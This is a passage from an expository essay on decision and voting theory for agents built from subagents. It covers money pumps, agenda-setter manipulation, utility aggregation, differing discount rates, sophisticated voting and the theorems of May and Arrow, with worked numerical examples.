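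Side payments could settle some disputes. If subagent 2 valued B at 5 instead of 2, it could pay the other two subagents 2 each to move from A to B, and all three would be better off by 1. With the original values, the gains and losses from every trade cancel out, so no payments could leave everyone better off.

#### Steering under a unanimous rule

In the example with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), the agenda setter used three votes to lead the subagents from (3, 2) to (−2.6, 8.6), which all of them liked less. They would presumably all support a rule against adopting any option that everyone likes less than an earlier one. The rule would block the last of those votes.

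It would not protect them from an agenda setter who wants (7, 3). This point loses a direct vote against (3, 2), but the agenda setter can first propose (3, −1.9), which passes with the votes of subagents 1 and 2.

| Option | Distance from subagent 1 | Distance from subagent 2 | Distance from subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 3.55 | 6.90 |
| (7, 3) | 7.62 | 3.16 | 4.47 |

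Subagents 2 and 3 then vote to move to (7, 3). Subagents 1 and 3 end up worse off than at the start, but subagent 2 is better off, so neither vote breaks the rule. A stricter rule would need the consent of subagent 2, which gains from the steering.

An agreement that requires every subagent's consent can stop the money pump but still allow the agenda setter to steer the outcome, because steering usually benefits at least one subagent, which can refuse to ban it.

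### Adding up utilities

A composite could prevent both problems by adopting a fixed ranking of all the options. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports one way to do this. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the theorem for an agent that acts for several people, called principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy Pareto-dominates it. If the principals have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

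With two principals, each option is a point on a graph, with its value to one principal on the horizontal axis and its value to the other on the vertical axis. Lotteries between two options fill in the straight line between their points, so the available points form a shape without dents. Some straight line therefore touches the shape at each Pareto-optimal point without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

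In the pizza example, sausage is best for both men. If the shop runs out of sausage, pepperoni and anchovy are the only Pareto-optimal toppings left. Pepperoni has the higher weighted sum unless David's weight is more than twice John's. With equal weights, the totals are 8 for sausage, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy, 3 for mushroom and 0 for cheese, which is the same ranking that the contract produced.

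The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the voting example, equal weights make A, B and C tie at 1 each. If subagent 1 has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.3 each, A scores 1.1, B scores 1.0 and C scores 0.9. A small change in the weights could put any of the three first. The subagents would have the same reasons to disagree about the weights as about the options, and anyone who could set the weights would have much of an agenda setter's power.

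Even equal weighting requires a common unit of utility. Doubling all of one subagent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but it has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight. Soares responds that the subagents' utilities alone don't determine how to combine them, so the subagents also need some shared view of what is fair.

### When the subagents disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's theorem fails if the principals start with different beliefs. As it learns more, a Pareto-optimal agent then has to shift weight toward the principals whose beliefs fit its observations better.

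Suppose two subagents have equal weights. One thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 percent, and the other thinks it is 20 percent. They agree that if it rains, the one that expected rain will get a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and that if it stays dry, they will swap those weights. The subagent that expects rain calculates its average future weight as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The other subagent gets the same answer from its own beliefs. Both expect more weight than the 0.5 they would keep if the weights were fixed.

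They can both expect this because the agreement is a bet. Each gives up influence in circumstances it considers unlikely and gains influence in those it considers likely. The same difficulty arises with Wentworth and Lorell's contracts, since John and David might disagree about which offers will come. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a contract possible again.

The resulting composite has no permanent priorities. Its choices after a wet week may conflict with those it would have made after a dry one. An agenda setter who controlled what the composite observed might be able to shift its weights, though Critch and Russell's result doesn't cover manipulation.

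### When some subagents are more patient than others

Differences in patience cause trouble even when the subagents have identical beliefs and tastes. Economists often describe patience with a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each day of delay. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5, and Patience, whose discount factor is 0.8. They both receive each reward, and they make joint decisions by adding up their utilities.

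A reward of 10 today has a total value of 20, while a reward of 15 tomorrow has a total value of 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they choose the 10. If both rewards are a day further away, the totals are 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they choose the 15. A day later, they will want to switch back to the 10. Constantine always prefers the earlier reward and Patience always prefers the later one, but whoever discounts less has more influence on the total when the rewards are further away.

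This makes a kind of money pump possible. Suppose the two are due to receive 10 tomorrow. An outsider could charge them a small fee to exchange it for 15 a day later, then tomorrow charge another fee to exchange the 15 for an immediate 10. Unless they looked ahead, they would accept both offers and end up with the 10 they were already due, minus two fees. A weighted sum prevents cycles on any one day, but the composite's preferences can still change between days.

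Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is general. If people have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences and treats time consistently must follow the preferences of one person alone. Their abstract *Collective Time Preferences* extends the conclusion to a single decision maker with several "personalities". Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for others who differed in patience. About three quarters of these planners favored immediate rewards in the same way as Constantine and Patience, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

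Switching to a vote doesn't solve the problem. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the work, voting rules that don't let one person dictate the outcome produce intransitive decisions. Differences in patience alone can create the familiar majority-vote cycle. In one example, three subagents agree on what each payment is worth on the day it arrives, but have discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2.

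| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Day after tomorrow | Value to subagent 1 (0.5) | Value to subagent 2 (0.9) | Value to subagent 3 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 110 | 0 | 70 | 114 | 37 |
| B | 0 | 135 | 0 | 67.5 | 121.5 | 27 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 100 | 65 | 121 | 44 |

Subagent 1 ranks the plans A, B, C; subagent 2 ranks them B, C, A; and subagent 3 ranks them C, A, B. These rankings match those in the original example, so they produce the same cycle.

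Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that shared decisions don't have to be inconsistent. They say Jackson and Yariv combine the requirement that a group stick to its plans with the requirement that it evaluate the future by the same standard every day. A group that gives up the second requirement can stick to its plans by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor each day.

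Constantine and Patience would then have weights in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8 tomorrow. An immediate 10 would score 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and 15 a day later would score 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. These are the same totals as today, so they would still choose to wait, and the outsider could not collect a second fee.

Constantine loses almost all influence in exchange for this consistency. After ten days, Patience's weight is about 110 times Constantine's. Constantine may have accepted this at the start, when the later days seemed to matter little, but would have strong reason to renegotiate once they arrived. The arrangement therefore needs a way to hold the members to it.

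### Whether a composite needs a single utility function

Many arguments about advanced AI rely on the idea that a system without a consistent utility function will end up harming itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He finds that none of the results AI safety researchers usually cite proves that an agent must act as though it maximizes expected utility to avoid the risk of choosing a strategy worse for it in some respect and better in none.

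The best known of these results, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is that an agent's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness. The theorem isn't about exploitation, so writers have to add a separate money-pump argument to show that an agent loses out by violating a condition. Thornley points out that these arguments depend on assumptions that may be false.

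Thornley examines a money pump for incomplete preferences. An agent has a Fabergé egg and has no preference between the egg and a lost wedding album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. He shows that an agent with this policy is immune to money pumps of this kind. If the agent knows which offers are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive preferences, the policy also never requires it to choose against its preferences.

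Thornley has a related answer to the pizza example. An agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni can accept both trades as a package, without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two in general. Wentworth replies that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responds that they can treat uncertain offers as lotteries and still have incomplete preferences.

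This weakens the case that subagents must converge on one utility function, but it doesn't defend majority cycles. With three subagents and no ties, a majority prefers one option in every pair. But these majority preferences form a cycle, and Thornley's policy is guaranteed to be free of conflict only when preferences contain no cycles.

The policy would still change the outcome in the voting example. Starting from A, the composite would accept C, then refuse B because B loses to A. The agenda setter could collect only one fee and could not steer the composite to B. But subagents 1 and 2 prefer B to C and have enough votes to adopt B, so the composite would need some way to make them follow the policy.

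### Where the pressure would come from

An agreement would benefit the subagents, but they won't necessarily make one. Something has to either make them notice the losses or change the composite on their behalf.

Losses to an exploiter give the subagents their most direct reason to agree, but these losses occur only if someone makes the offers. A composite can have a cycle for years without losing anything if it receives only one proposal at a time and never sees an old option again. The savings also have to exceed the cost of reaching an agreement. If the fee is 0.3 per round trip and negotiating costs each subagent 1, the agreement has to prevent at least four trips to be worthwhile.

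Even if the subagents understand nothing about the exploitation, composites that lose money may disappear or attract fewer users, while those that happen to resist exploitation survive. Selection among competing systems works this way only if there are many competitors and the losses are large enough to affect which of them succeed. Forgone gains also give outsiders an incentive to help, since, as Wentworth and Lorell note, an outsider could arrange the missing contract in exchange for a share of the benefits.

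Training could play a similar role for an AI system. Wentworth and Lorell mention stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to improve its performance, as a process that might shape preferences in advance. But training can penalize a round trip only if the system makes one during training or in a situation that resembles it. If the tasks never again offer an option that the composite gave up, the cycle doesn't hurt performance and training doesn't select against it.

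A designer could forbid paid round trips without waiting for losses or for the subagents' consent. But the designer might not want the agent to have a single utility function. Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences because this might make it easier to ensure that they let people shut them down. Wentworth and Lorell developed their argument partly in response, and they think it counts against such proposals. A designer who shares Thornley's aim would try to prevent cycles while keeping the agent's preferences incomplete.

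Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their model is inconsistent, because its subagents ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts. They suggest that this makes sense if a designer or a training process does the planning. A voting composite raises the same difficulty. The money pump works on subagents that judge each vote by itself, and such subagents would see no reason to make a pact. Subagents that understood the need for a pact might also consider later votes when they voted, so the agenda setter would face strategic voters even before they made one.

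## Whether voters who look ahead are protected

An agenda setter can lead sincere voters around a majority cycle because these voters judge each pair of options by itself. A sophisticated voter uses backward induction to work out the final outcome of each choice, and votes for the one whose outcome they prefer.

Suppose the three subagents that rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B vote first on A against B, then on the winner against C. Nothing follows the last vote, so each subagent votes there for the option it prefers. C would beat A in that vote, and B would beat C, so a first-round vote for A is in effect a vote for C. Subagent 1 likes A best, but it prefers B to C, so it joins subagent 2 in voting for B. The composite ends up with B, whereas sincere voting would have given it C.

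The agenda setter can still get any of the three options, but she needs a different order:

| First round | Second round | Outcome with sincere voting | Outcome with sophisticated voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| C against A | Winner against B | B | A |

Instead of bringing in her favorite last, she should finish with the option that her favorite beats.

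### Agendas announced in advance

Voters who look ahead restrict the agenda setter more when one option covers another. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. *The uncovered set and its applications* (Bianco, Kam and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Nicholas Miller, who showed that the set is never empty and contains no Pareto-dominated option. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

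In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if an agenda setter has to announce the whole agenda before voting starts and the voters are sophisticated, she can get any option that the status quo does not cover, and nothing else. An early version of their work, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluded that the majority relation alone is little help in predicting how an institution will behave, because the way the institution builds agendas constrains the outcome.

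If the status quo doesn't cover the option the agenda setter wants, that option beats either the status quo or a third option that beats the status quo. In the first case, she only has to propose it. In the second, she puts it against the status quo and announces that the winner will face the third option. The voters can see that the third option will win if they keep the status quo. A majority prefers the agenda setter's option to the third option, so her option wins both votes.

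The agenda setter can reach only outcomes within two steps of the status quo in the majority relation, because her target and the status quo would face the same later proposals. To survive, the target must beat every outcome those proposals could lead to. The status quo can lose only to the target or to one of those outcomes. The target therefore beats either the status quo itself or an outcome that beats the status quo.

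This explains the limit of *d* + 4*r* that Feld and colleagues give for an announced agenda when the options are points in space. The starting point is a distance *d* from the yolk's center, and each of the two steps can add at most 2*r*, where *r* is the yolk's radius.

This still leaves the agenda setter with plenty of power in a small group. In the earlier example, subagents with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5) start at (3, 2), and the agenda setter wants (7, 3). She can put (7, 3) against (3, 2) and announce that the winner will face (3, −1.9). If the subagents keep (3, 2), subagents 1 and 2 will vote for (3, −1.9) in the next round. That point is 6.90 units from subagent 3's ideal point, while (7, 3) is only 4.47 away. Because subagent 3 looks ahead, it joins subagent 2 in voting for (7, 3), although it would much rather stay at (3, 2).

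Sophisticated voters with an announced agenda will never finish at an option that all of them like less than the status quo, so the subagents are safe from (−2.6, 8.6). If every voter prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* covers *y*, because any majority that prefers something else to *x* also prefers it to *y*. Sophisticated voters never finish at an option that the status quo covers.

Shepsle and Weingast thought their limit was loose and would usually let an agenda setter get close to her ideal point. Feld and colleagues note that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that the limit would be tighter in a larger group with a smaller yolk. The size of the uncovered set can vary a great deal even among groups with the same number of voters. Bianco and colleagues designed two five-player experiments that differed only in the location of one player's ideal point. The uncovered set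 took up about 64 percent of the Pareto set (all outcomes that aren't Pareto-dominated) in one experiment and 18 percent in the other.

They also reexamined Fiorina and Plott's committee experiments. In one series, 12 of 15 committees chose a point in the uncovered set, and another came very close. Those committees had no single agenda setter, so the results show only where open debate tends to end.

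The limit also depends on the voting procedure. Shepsle and Weingast assumed an amendment agenda, in which the winner of each vote faces the next option. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found the exact conditions for an option to win under that procedure and showed that the possible outcomes may be only part of the uncovered set. But *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that legislatures and committees often use other kinds of agenda. When the agenda setter can choose any form that common parliamentary practice allows, her influence grows, even if everyone votes strategically.

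### Proposals in real time

An announced agenda also constrains the agenda setter, because she can't change a proposal after seeing how a vote went. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if she can choose each proposal when its turn comes. In each of a known number of rounds, she proposes an option, and the group votes on it against the current one. Only the option left after the last round takes effect. She can't commit to later proposals, and the voters know this and look ahead.

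Their example has four options, three voters and an agenda setter who doesn't vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The status quo is *z*, which the agenda setter likes least. By two votes to one, *y* beats *z*, *x* beats *y*, and *w* beats *x*. But all three voters prefer *z* to *w*, so *z* covers *w*. With an announced agenda, the best she could get is *x*.

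If she can adapt her proposals, three rounds are enough to get *w*. In the last round, she will propose her favorite among the options that can beat the current one. If *z* is still in place, she will propose *y*. If *y* is in place, she will propose *x*, and if *x* is in place, *w*. The voters can therefore predict the outcome from any position:

| Rounds left | Outcome from *z* | Outcome from *y* | Outcome from *x* | Outcome from *w* |
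|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| 2 | *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| 3 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

She begins by proposing *y*. With two rounds left after this vote, the group will end at *w* if *y* passes, and at *x* if it fails and *z* stays in place. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*, even though *y* is voter 1's last choice. She then proposes *x*. The voters expect to end at *w* if it passes and at *x* if it fails, so voters 1 and 3 approve it, even though this replaces voter 3's first choice with its last. In the final round, the same two voters replace *x* with *w*.

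All three voters would have been better off with *z*, even though none of them miscalculated. They never get to vote for keeping *z* permanently, because if *z* survived to the last round, voters 2 and 3 would choose *y* over it, and everyone knows that from the start.

#### When the agenda setter always wins

Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every option except the agenda setter's favorite, she and a majority both prefer some other option. In the example, she and a majority prefer *y* to *z*, *x* to *y*, and *w* to *x*. Their main theorem covers any finite list on which nobody is indifferent between two options. If the list has *m* options and there are at least *m* − 1 rounds, the agenda setter gets her favorite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable.

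Each round effectively moves the predicted outcome to the option the agenda setter likes best among those a majority prefers to the previous prediction. If the choice is manipulable, these moves can't stop before they reach her favorite. Each move gives her a better option than the last, so no option can come up twice, and with *m* options, *m* − 1 moves are always enough.

The agenda setter can get stuck if the condition fails. Suppose *x* beat both *w* and *z*, while *w* beat *y*, *y* beat *z*, and *z* beat *w*. If *z* were in place in the last round, she would propose *x*, her favorite among the options that could pass. In any earlier round, the voters would know that they could get *x* by refusing her proposals, and a majority prefers *x* to *w*, so she would never get *w*, however many rounds there were.

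She could have got *w* by committing to propose *w* first and then *y*. The voters would have accepted *w* because refusing it would have left them with *y*. Without that commitment, they know she will be tempted to propose *x* instead of *y*, so the threat doesn't work.

Ali and colleagues find that a short list of fixed options may or may not be manipulable if preferences are random. Manipulability is much more common if an agenda setter can write new proposals or offer money.

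### Three dimensions, or a little money

When options are points in space and everyone prefers points closer to their ideal, the choice is almost always manipulable in three or more dimensions. In exactly three dimensions, this holds whenever no four ideal points, including the agenda setter's own, lie in the same plane. Given enough rounds, the setter can then get as close to her ideal point as she likes, provided that voters who are indifferent between two outcomes always break the tie the same way.

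To see why, consider any point other than the agenda setter's ideal, and a plane through it at a right angle to the direction of her ideal. A small step within this plane barely changes the distance to her ideal. If that distance is 10 units, a step of 0.1 increases it to only 10.0005. A majority will favor some small step in the plane unless the voters' ideal points line up in an exceptional way, much as an unbeaten point is rare in two dimensions. The agenda setter can then tilt that step slightly toward her ideal. She gains more from the tilt than she lost by moving sideways, and if the tilt is small enough, she keeps the majority.

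In two dimensions, the plane shrinks to a line, and the median voter on that line may prefer not to move. The choice is never manipulable if the agenda setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points, as it does for the setter who wants (7, 3). If she makes her proposals in real time, starting from (3, 2), her best last-round proposal is about (5.6, 3.55). With two or more rounds, she can get to about (6.1, 2.5), which subagents 1 and 2 prefer to (5.6, 3.55). She is stuck there, roughly one unit short of her target, because any move closer would displease subagent 1 and at least one of the others. With an announced agenda, she could have reached (7, 3) exactly.

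A third dimension would free the agenda setter from these limits. Ali and colleagues show that she benefits from tying a decision to another issue, even one that is already settled the way she wants. If a composite compares plans only by cost and completion time, adding risk as a third criterion could therefore give her more power. Broad agreement among the subagents wouldn't protect them much. With an announced agenda, she can hardly move a group whose ideal points are close together, but if she can adapt her proposals in three dimensions, she can lead the same group to a point far outside the range of its members' wishes.

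Similarly, any choice becomes manipulable if the agenda setter can combine it with payments that shift value between participants. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

Suppose three voters have 30 dollars each, and the agenda setter can propose any way of dividing the 90 dollars among the four of them:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Agenda setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
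| First proposal | 30.01 | 30.01 | 0.00 | 29.98 |
| Second proposal | 30.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 59.97 |
| Third proposal | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 89.97 |

Sincere voters would accept each division because two of them each gain a cent. Sophisticated voters reach the same result. If they reject the first proposal, only two rounds remain, which lead to the second division in the table. Voters 2 and 3 each get a cent more from the third division than from the second, so they approve the first proposal. Voter 3 votes to give up 30 dollars because it expects to lose nearly all of that money anyway.

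A stricter voting rule slows this down but doesn't stop it. If passing a proposal takes *q* of *n* votes, the agenda setter needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any threshold up to two thirds. With five subagents and a threshold of four votes, she needs five rounds. The result doesn't cover a rule that lets any one subagent block a proposal.

Side payments can help subagents settle a dispute, but they make the composite easier to exploit if the agenda setter controls which payments come to a vote. She may not have to pay anyone, since Ali and colleagues note that in equilibrium the ability to offer money is enough.

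### Negotiations without a deadline

The agenda setter's power in these examples comes partly from the last round, when she makes an offer that nobody can revise. Ali and colleagues compare their result with those of Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014), who assumed that negotiations can go on indefinitely. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, negotiations end only when a proposal fails or the agenda setter proposes to keep the current option.

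With the preferences from the four-option example, the agenda setter then does much worse:

- From *w*, she keeps *w*, which is her favorite.
- From *x*, she proposes *w*, and it passes because a majority prefers it to *x*.
- From *y*, she can't move the group. The voters know that *x* would soon lead to *w*, and a majority prefers *y* to *w*.
- From *z*, she can therefore get *y* but nothing better.

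With three rounds, she could get from *z* to *w*. In a last round, she can offer *x* and the voters can be sure that she won't replace it with *w* afterward. Without a last round, she can't guarantee this, so the voters refuse *x*.

This holds for any finite list of options, provided nobody is indifferent between any two of them. When the number of rounds is known, the agenda setter never does worse with more rounds. But she does at least as well with a single round as with no limit. She may therefore want to create a deadline, for example by presenting a crisis or tying the decision to something else that has one.

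Participants don't have to know the deadline from the beginning. If payments are possible, it is generally enough for everyone to learn of it three rounds in advance. Ali and colleagues consider this a modest requirement when rounds are short. A composite that could hold thousands of votes a second would meet it even more easily. A limit on computing time or on the number of proposals would serve as a deadline, and a developer might well set one just to make sure the voting stops.

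### The paid round trip

The four-option example can also show whether foresight protects a composite from a money pump. Ali and colleagues don't present it this way, but their voters' preferences match those of the three subagents if *z* is A, *y* is C after one fee, *x* is B after two fees, and *w* is A after three fees. An agenda setter who cares only about money would rank these options in the same order as their agenda setter does.

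Suppose, as before, that a subagent's first choice is worth 2, its second 1 and its third 0, and that each fee costs every subagent 0.1. The best outcome for the agenda setter depends on how the voting works:

| Voting | Where the composite ends up | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | A | 3 |
| Sophisticated, agenda announced in advance | B | 2 |
| Sophisticated, real-time proposals, three rounds | A | 3 |
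| Sophisticated, real-time proposals, no deadline | C | 1 |

Foresight prevents the full round trip if the agenda setter must announce her agenda in advance. Every subagent prefers A for free to A after three fees, so the status quo covers that outcome. Foresight also prevents it if there is no deadline, because the final outcome must then be either the status quo or something a majority prefers to it. In both cases, the agenda setter can still steer the composite away from A and collect at least one fee.

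When there is a deadline and proposals are made in real time, subagents that look ahead can still be led through a series of votes back to where they started, and whoever sets the agenda can still steer the outcome. Each subagent ends up 0.3 worse off than if the composite had never voted. Rabinowicz's money pump against a single agent that looks ahead works in much the same way.

Making every accepted proposal final wouldn't protect the composite. Ali and colleagues prove that the outcome is the same whether an accepted proposal ends the voting or stays open to amendment. In the example, the agenda setter could open by offering to leave the composite at A in return for three fees. If the subagents refused, they would expect to end up with B after paying two fees. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A with three fees to B with two, so the offer would pass at once. The voting record would show the composite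 paying to keep what it already had, but it wouldn't show a cycle.

### When others can make proposals

All these results assume that only one person can make proposals. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) lets any voter add an option and assumes that each voter foresees what the others will add. If the voting rule always picks an outcome that isn't Pareto-dominated by anything else on the agenda, the final outcome won't be Pareto-dominated by any possible option, whether or not it is on the agenda. This would rule out voters paying to end up back at the status quo, as long as keeping it for free was one of the options.

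One of their examples uses the rankings of the three subagents, with A as the status quo. Someone proposes C, which would beat A. Subagent 1 likes C least and responds by proposing B. The votes take place in reverse order of proposal, so the status quo is voted on last. B beats C in the first vote and then loses to A. The subagents vote sincerely here, and the composite stays at A because subagent 1 looks ahead when making proposals.

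Gersbach and Valkanova (2024), in *Voting with Random Proposers*, address the agenda setter's power by drawing a new proposer at random in each round. They consider options on a line and voters with single-peaked preferences, so the median voter's ideal point is the Condorcet winner. In their model, the group reaches it within a few rounds, and often within two.

Proposers choose the median because the next proposer could otherwise move the group further from what they want. Suppose the options run from 0 to 1, voters are spread evenly along the line, and the first of two proposers has an ideal point of 0.3. If she gets the group to adopt 0.3, a next proposer from the far end could win with anything up to 0.7. Her expected loss, measured by squared distance from her ideal point, is about 0.07. If she proposes the median, 0.5, nobody can move the group away from it, and her loss is 0.04.

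When proposers behave this way, sincere and sophisticated voters choose the same winner in every round, so the subagents wouldn't need to look ahead when they vote. But preferences on a line contain no majority cycle, so the result doesn't show that random proposers would protect a group whose majorities do cycle.

### What the subagents would need to know

To benefit from an announced agenda, subagents must know which options on it beat which others, as Feld and colleagues specify. A composite could provide this information by letting each subagent see how the others score every option. Subagents that saw only their own scores would have to guess how later votes would go.

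When the agenda setter makes proposals in real time, voters also have to predict offers she hasn't made yet. To do this, they need to know what she wants and how many rounds remain. The calculation is easy for four options but much harder for plans with many features.

*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies voters who each have only a private signal about circumstances that affect them all. An agenda setter keeps making proposals until one passes. If the signals are equally precise, then as they become very accurate and the players very patient, the setter can do as well as if she knew everything. She can also benefit from being unable to commit to a single proposal and, surprisingly, from a rule that requires more votes.

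The subagents also have to know whether the others are looking ahead. In the four-option example, the agenda setter gets her favorite whether the voters are all sincere or all sophisticated. Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for a mixed group would depend on which voters were sophisticated and in what way.

The paid round trip shows this. Suppose subagent 1 votes sincerely while the other two look ahead, and everyone knows it. Subagent 1 will vote to keep A in every round, so the agenda setter loses its vote for the early moves, and the other two won't agree on any that would lead to the full round trip. She can only move the composite to C in the last round and collect one fee. If subagent 2 is the sincere one instead, the agenda setter still gets all three fees, and needs only two rounds. She can propose the option "B after two fees" in the first round, and subagent 2 votes for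 it because B is its first choice.

Ali and colleagues also leave open how much voters could protect themselves by forming blocs. Subagents 1 and 3 could keep A for free by rejecting every proposal, and both would prefer that to paying for the round trip. But if A were still in place in the last round, the agenda setter would offer C, which subagent 3 likes best. Unless subagent 3 were bound by an agreement to reject C, it would accept, and subagent 1 would get its last choice.

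## Which decision rules resist an agenda setter, and what they cost

Looking ahead doesn't reliably protect subagents whose majorities cycle, so a designer might change the voting rule instead. Some rules stop the group from paying to go around a cycle and end up where it started, but still let the agenda setter steer the outcome. Others prevent both, but they depend on the subagents reporting honestly or make it very hard to leave the status quo.

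### Why two options always lead back to majority rule

Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that always gives a result, treats voters alike and options alike, and responds when a voter changes sides. His theorem covers rules that use only the voters' preferences, not how strongly they hold them. Because such a rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes for each option can matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping the options' names changes nothing, so the result has to be a tie. One voter's change of side then breaks the tie, and more changes in the same direction can't reverse the result, so the option with more votes always wins.

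Any voting method that meets these conditions becomes majority rule when the ballot has only two options, whatever it does with longer ones. The three subagents rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so an agenda setter who offers two options at a time can lead them around the full cycle under any such method.

### Putting every option on one ballot

The composite could refuse to vote on pairs and make one choice from the full list. Three well-known approaches work this way:

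- **The Borda count** gives an option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.
- **Condorcet methods** choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and fall back on another rule if there isn't. Condorcet's own fallback was to discard the weakest majority.
- **Maximal lotteries** choose at random, with probabilities set so that no rival option beats the lottery's pick by majority vote on average. Researchers have also proposed them for training language models.

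None of these rules picks a single best option for the three subagents. Under the Borda count, A, B and C get 3 points each. Condorcet's fallback also leaves a tie, because the three majorities are equally large. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Against A, for example, it is equally likely to pick A, B (which loses to A by one vote) or C (which beats A by one vote), so its average margin is zero. If the lottery instead picked A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C would beat it by a quarter of a vote on average.

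Hoang (2017) calls the lottery a natural extension of the Condorcet winner. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, quote the economist Hervé Moulin's view that a Condorcet method picks "a reasonable substitute" when no Condorcet winner exists. They don't consider the Borda count a majority method. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

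With one ballot, the agenda setter can't choose the order of votes, but she may still choose which options are listed. If she leaves off C, A beats B under all three approaches. If she leaves off A, B wins, and if she leaves off B, C wins.

She can also steer a Borda count by adding an option. Suppose she wants A, and adds "A with a fee". Every subagent ranks it just below A:

| Option | Points from subagent 1 | Points from subagent 2 | Points from subagent 3 | Total |
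|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A with a fee | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Nobody would choose "A with a fee" over A, yet adding it breaks the tie in A's favor. Adding a worse version of B would make B win in the same way. Maximal lotteries resist this manipulation because they give "A with a fee" a probability of zero and leave A, B and C at one-third each.

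A single ballot also needs a complete list of options at the start. Elections have one because nominations close before the vote. Miller treats election rules separately from the sequences of pairwise votes that parliaments use for motions and amendments. A composite that receives proposals over time is more like a parliament. It could collect proposals and vote at fixed intervals, but each ballot would include the previous winner, so an agenda setter who submitted one proposal per interval would again be setting up a series of pairwise votes.

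### Arrow's theorem

The Borda count allows the trick with the extra option because the result between A and C also depends on how the subagents rank other options. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives rules this out by requiring that the group's preference between two options depend only on how the voters rank those two.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. It shows that one voter must be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail, if a rule meets these conditions:

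- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's preferences are always transitive.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The irrelevant alternatives are independent in the sense above.

May's theorem gives a quick proof of a weaker result than Arrow's. Independence requires the group to decide each pair by looking at that pair alone. If the group also treats all voters equally, treats all options equally, and responds to every vote, it has to decide each pair by majority, and the three subagents show that majorities can form a cycle. Arrow's theorem is much stronger because it replaces equal treatment of voters with the minimal requirement that no voter be a dictator.

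Transitivity prevents a composite from making circular trades, and independence prevents an agenda setter from changing the result between two options by adding a third. No rule based on rankings alone can guarantee both without a dictator, unless the subagents' possible rankings are limited, for example to single-peaked ones. Without such a limit, majority voting can violate transitivity, and the Borda count can violate independence.

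Weakening Arrow's transitivity requirement doesn't help much. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) kept Arrow's other conditions but required only that the group's preferences contain no cycles. They proved that if there are more options than voters, some voter must be able to veto a minimum share of the pairwise decisions, and that this share rises to nearly all of them as the number of options grows.

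### When subagents misreport their rankings

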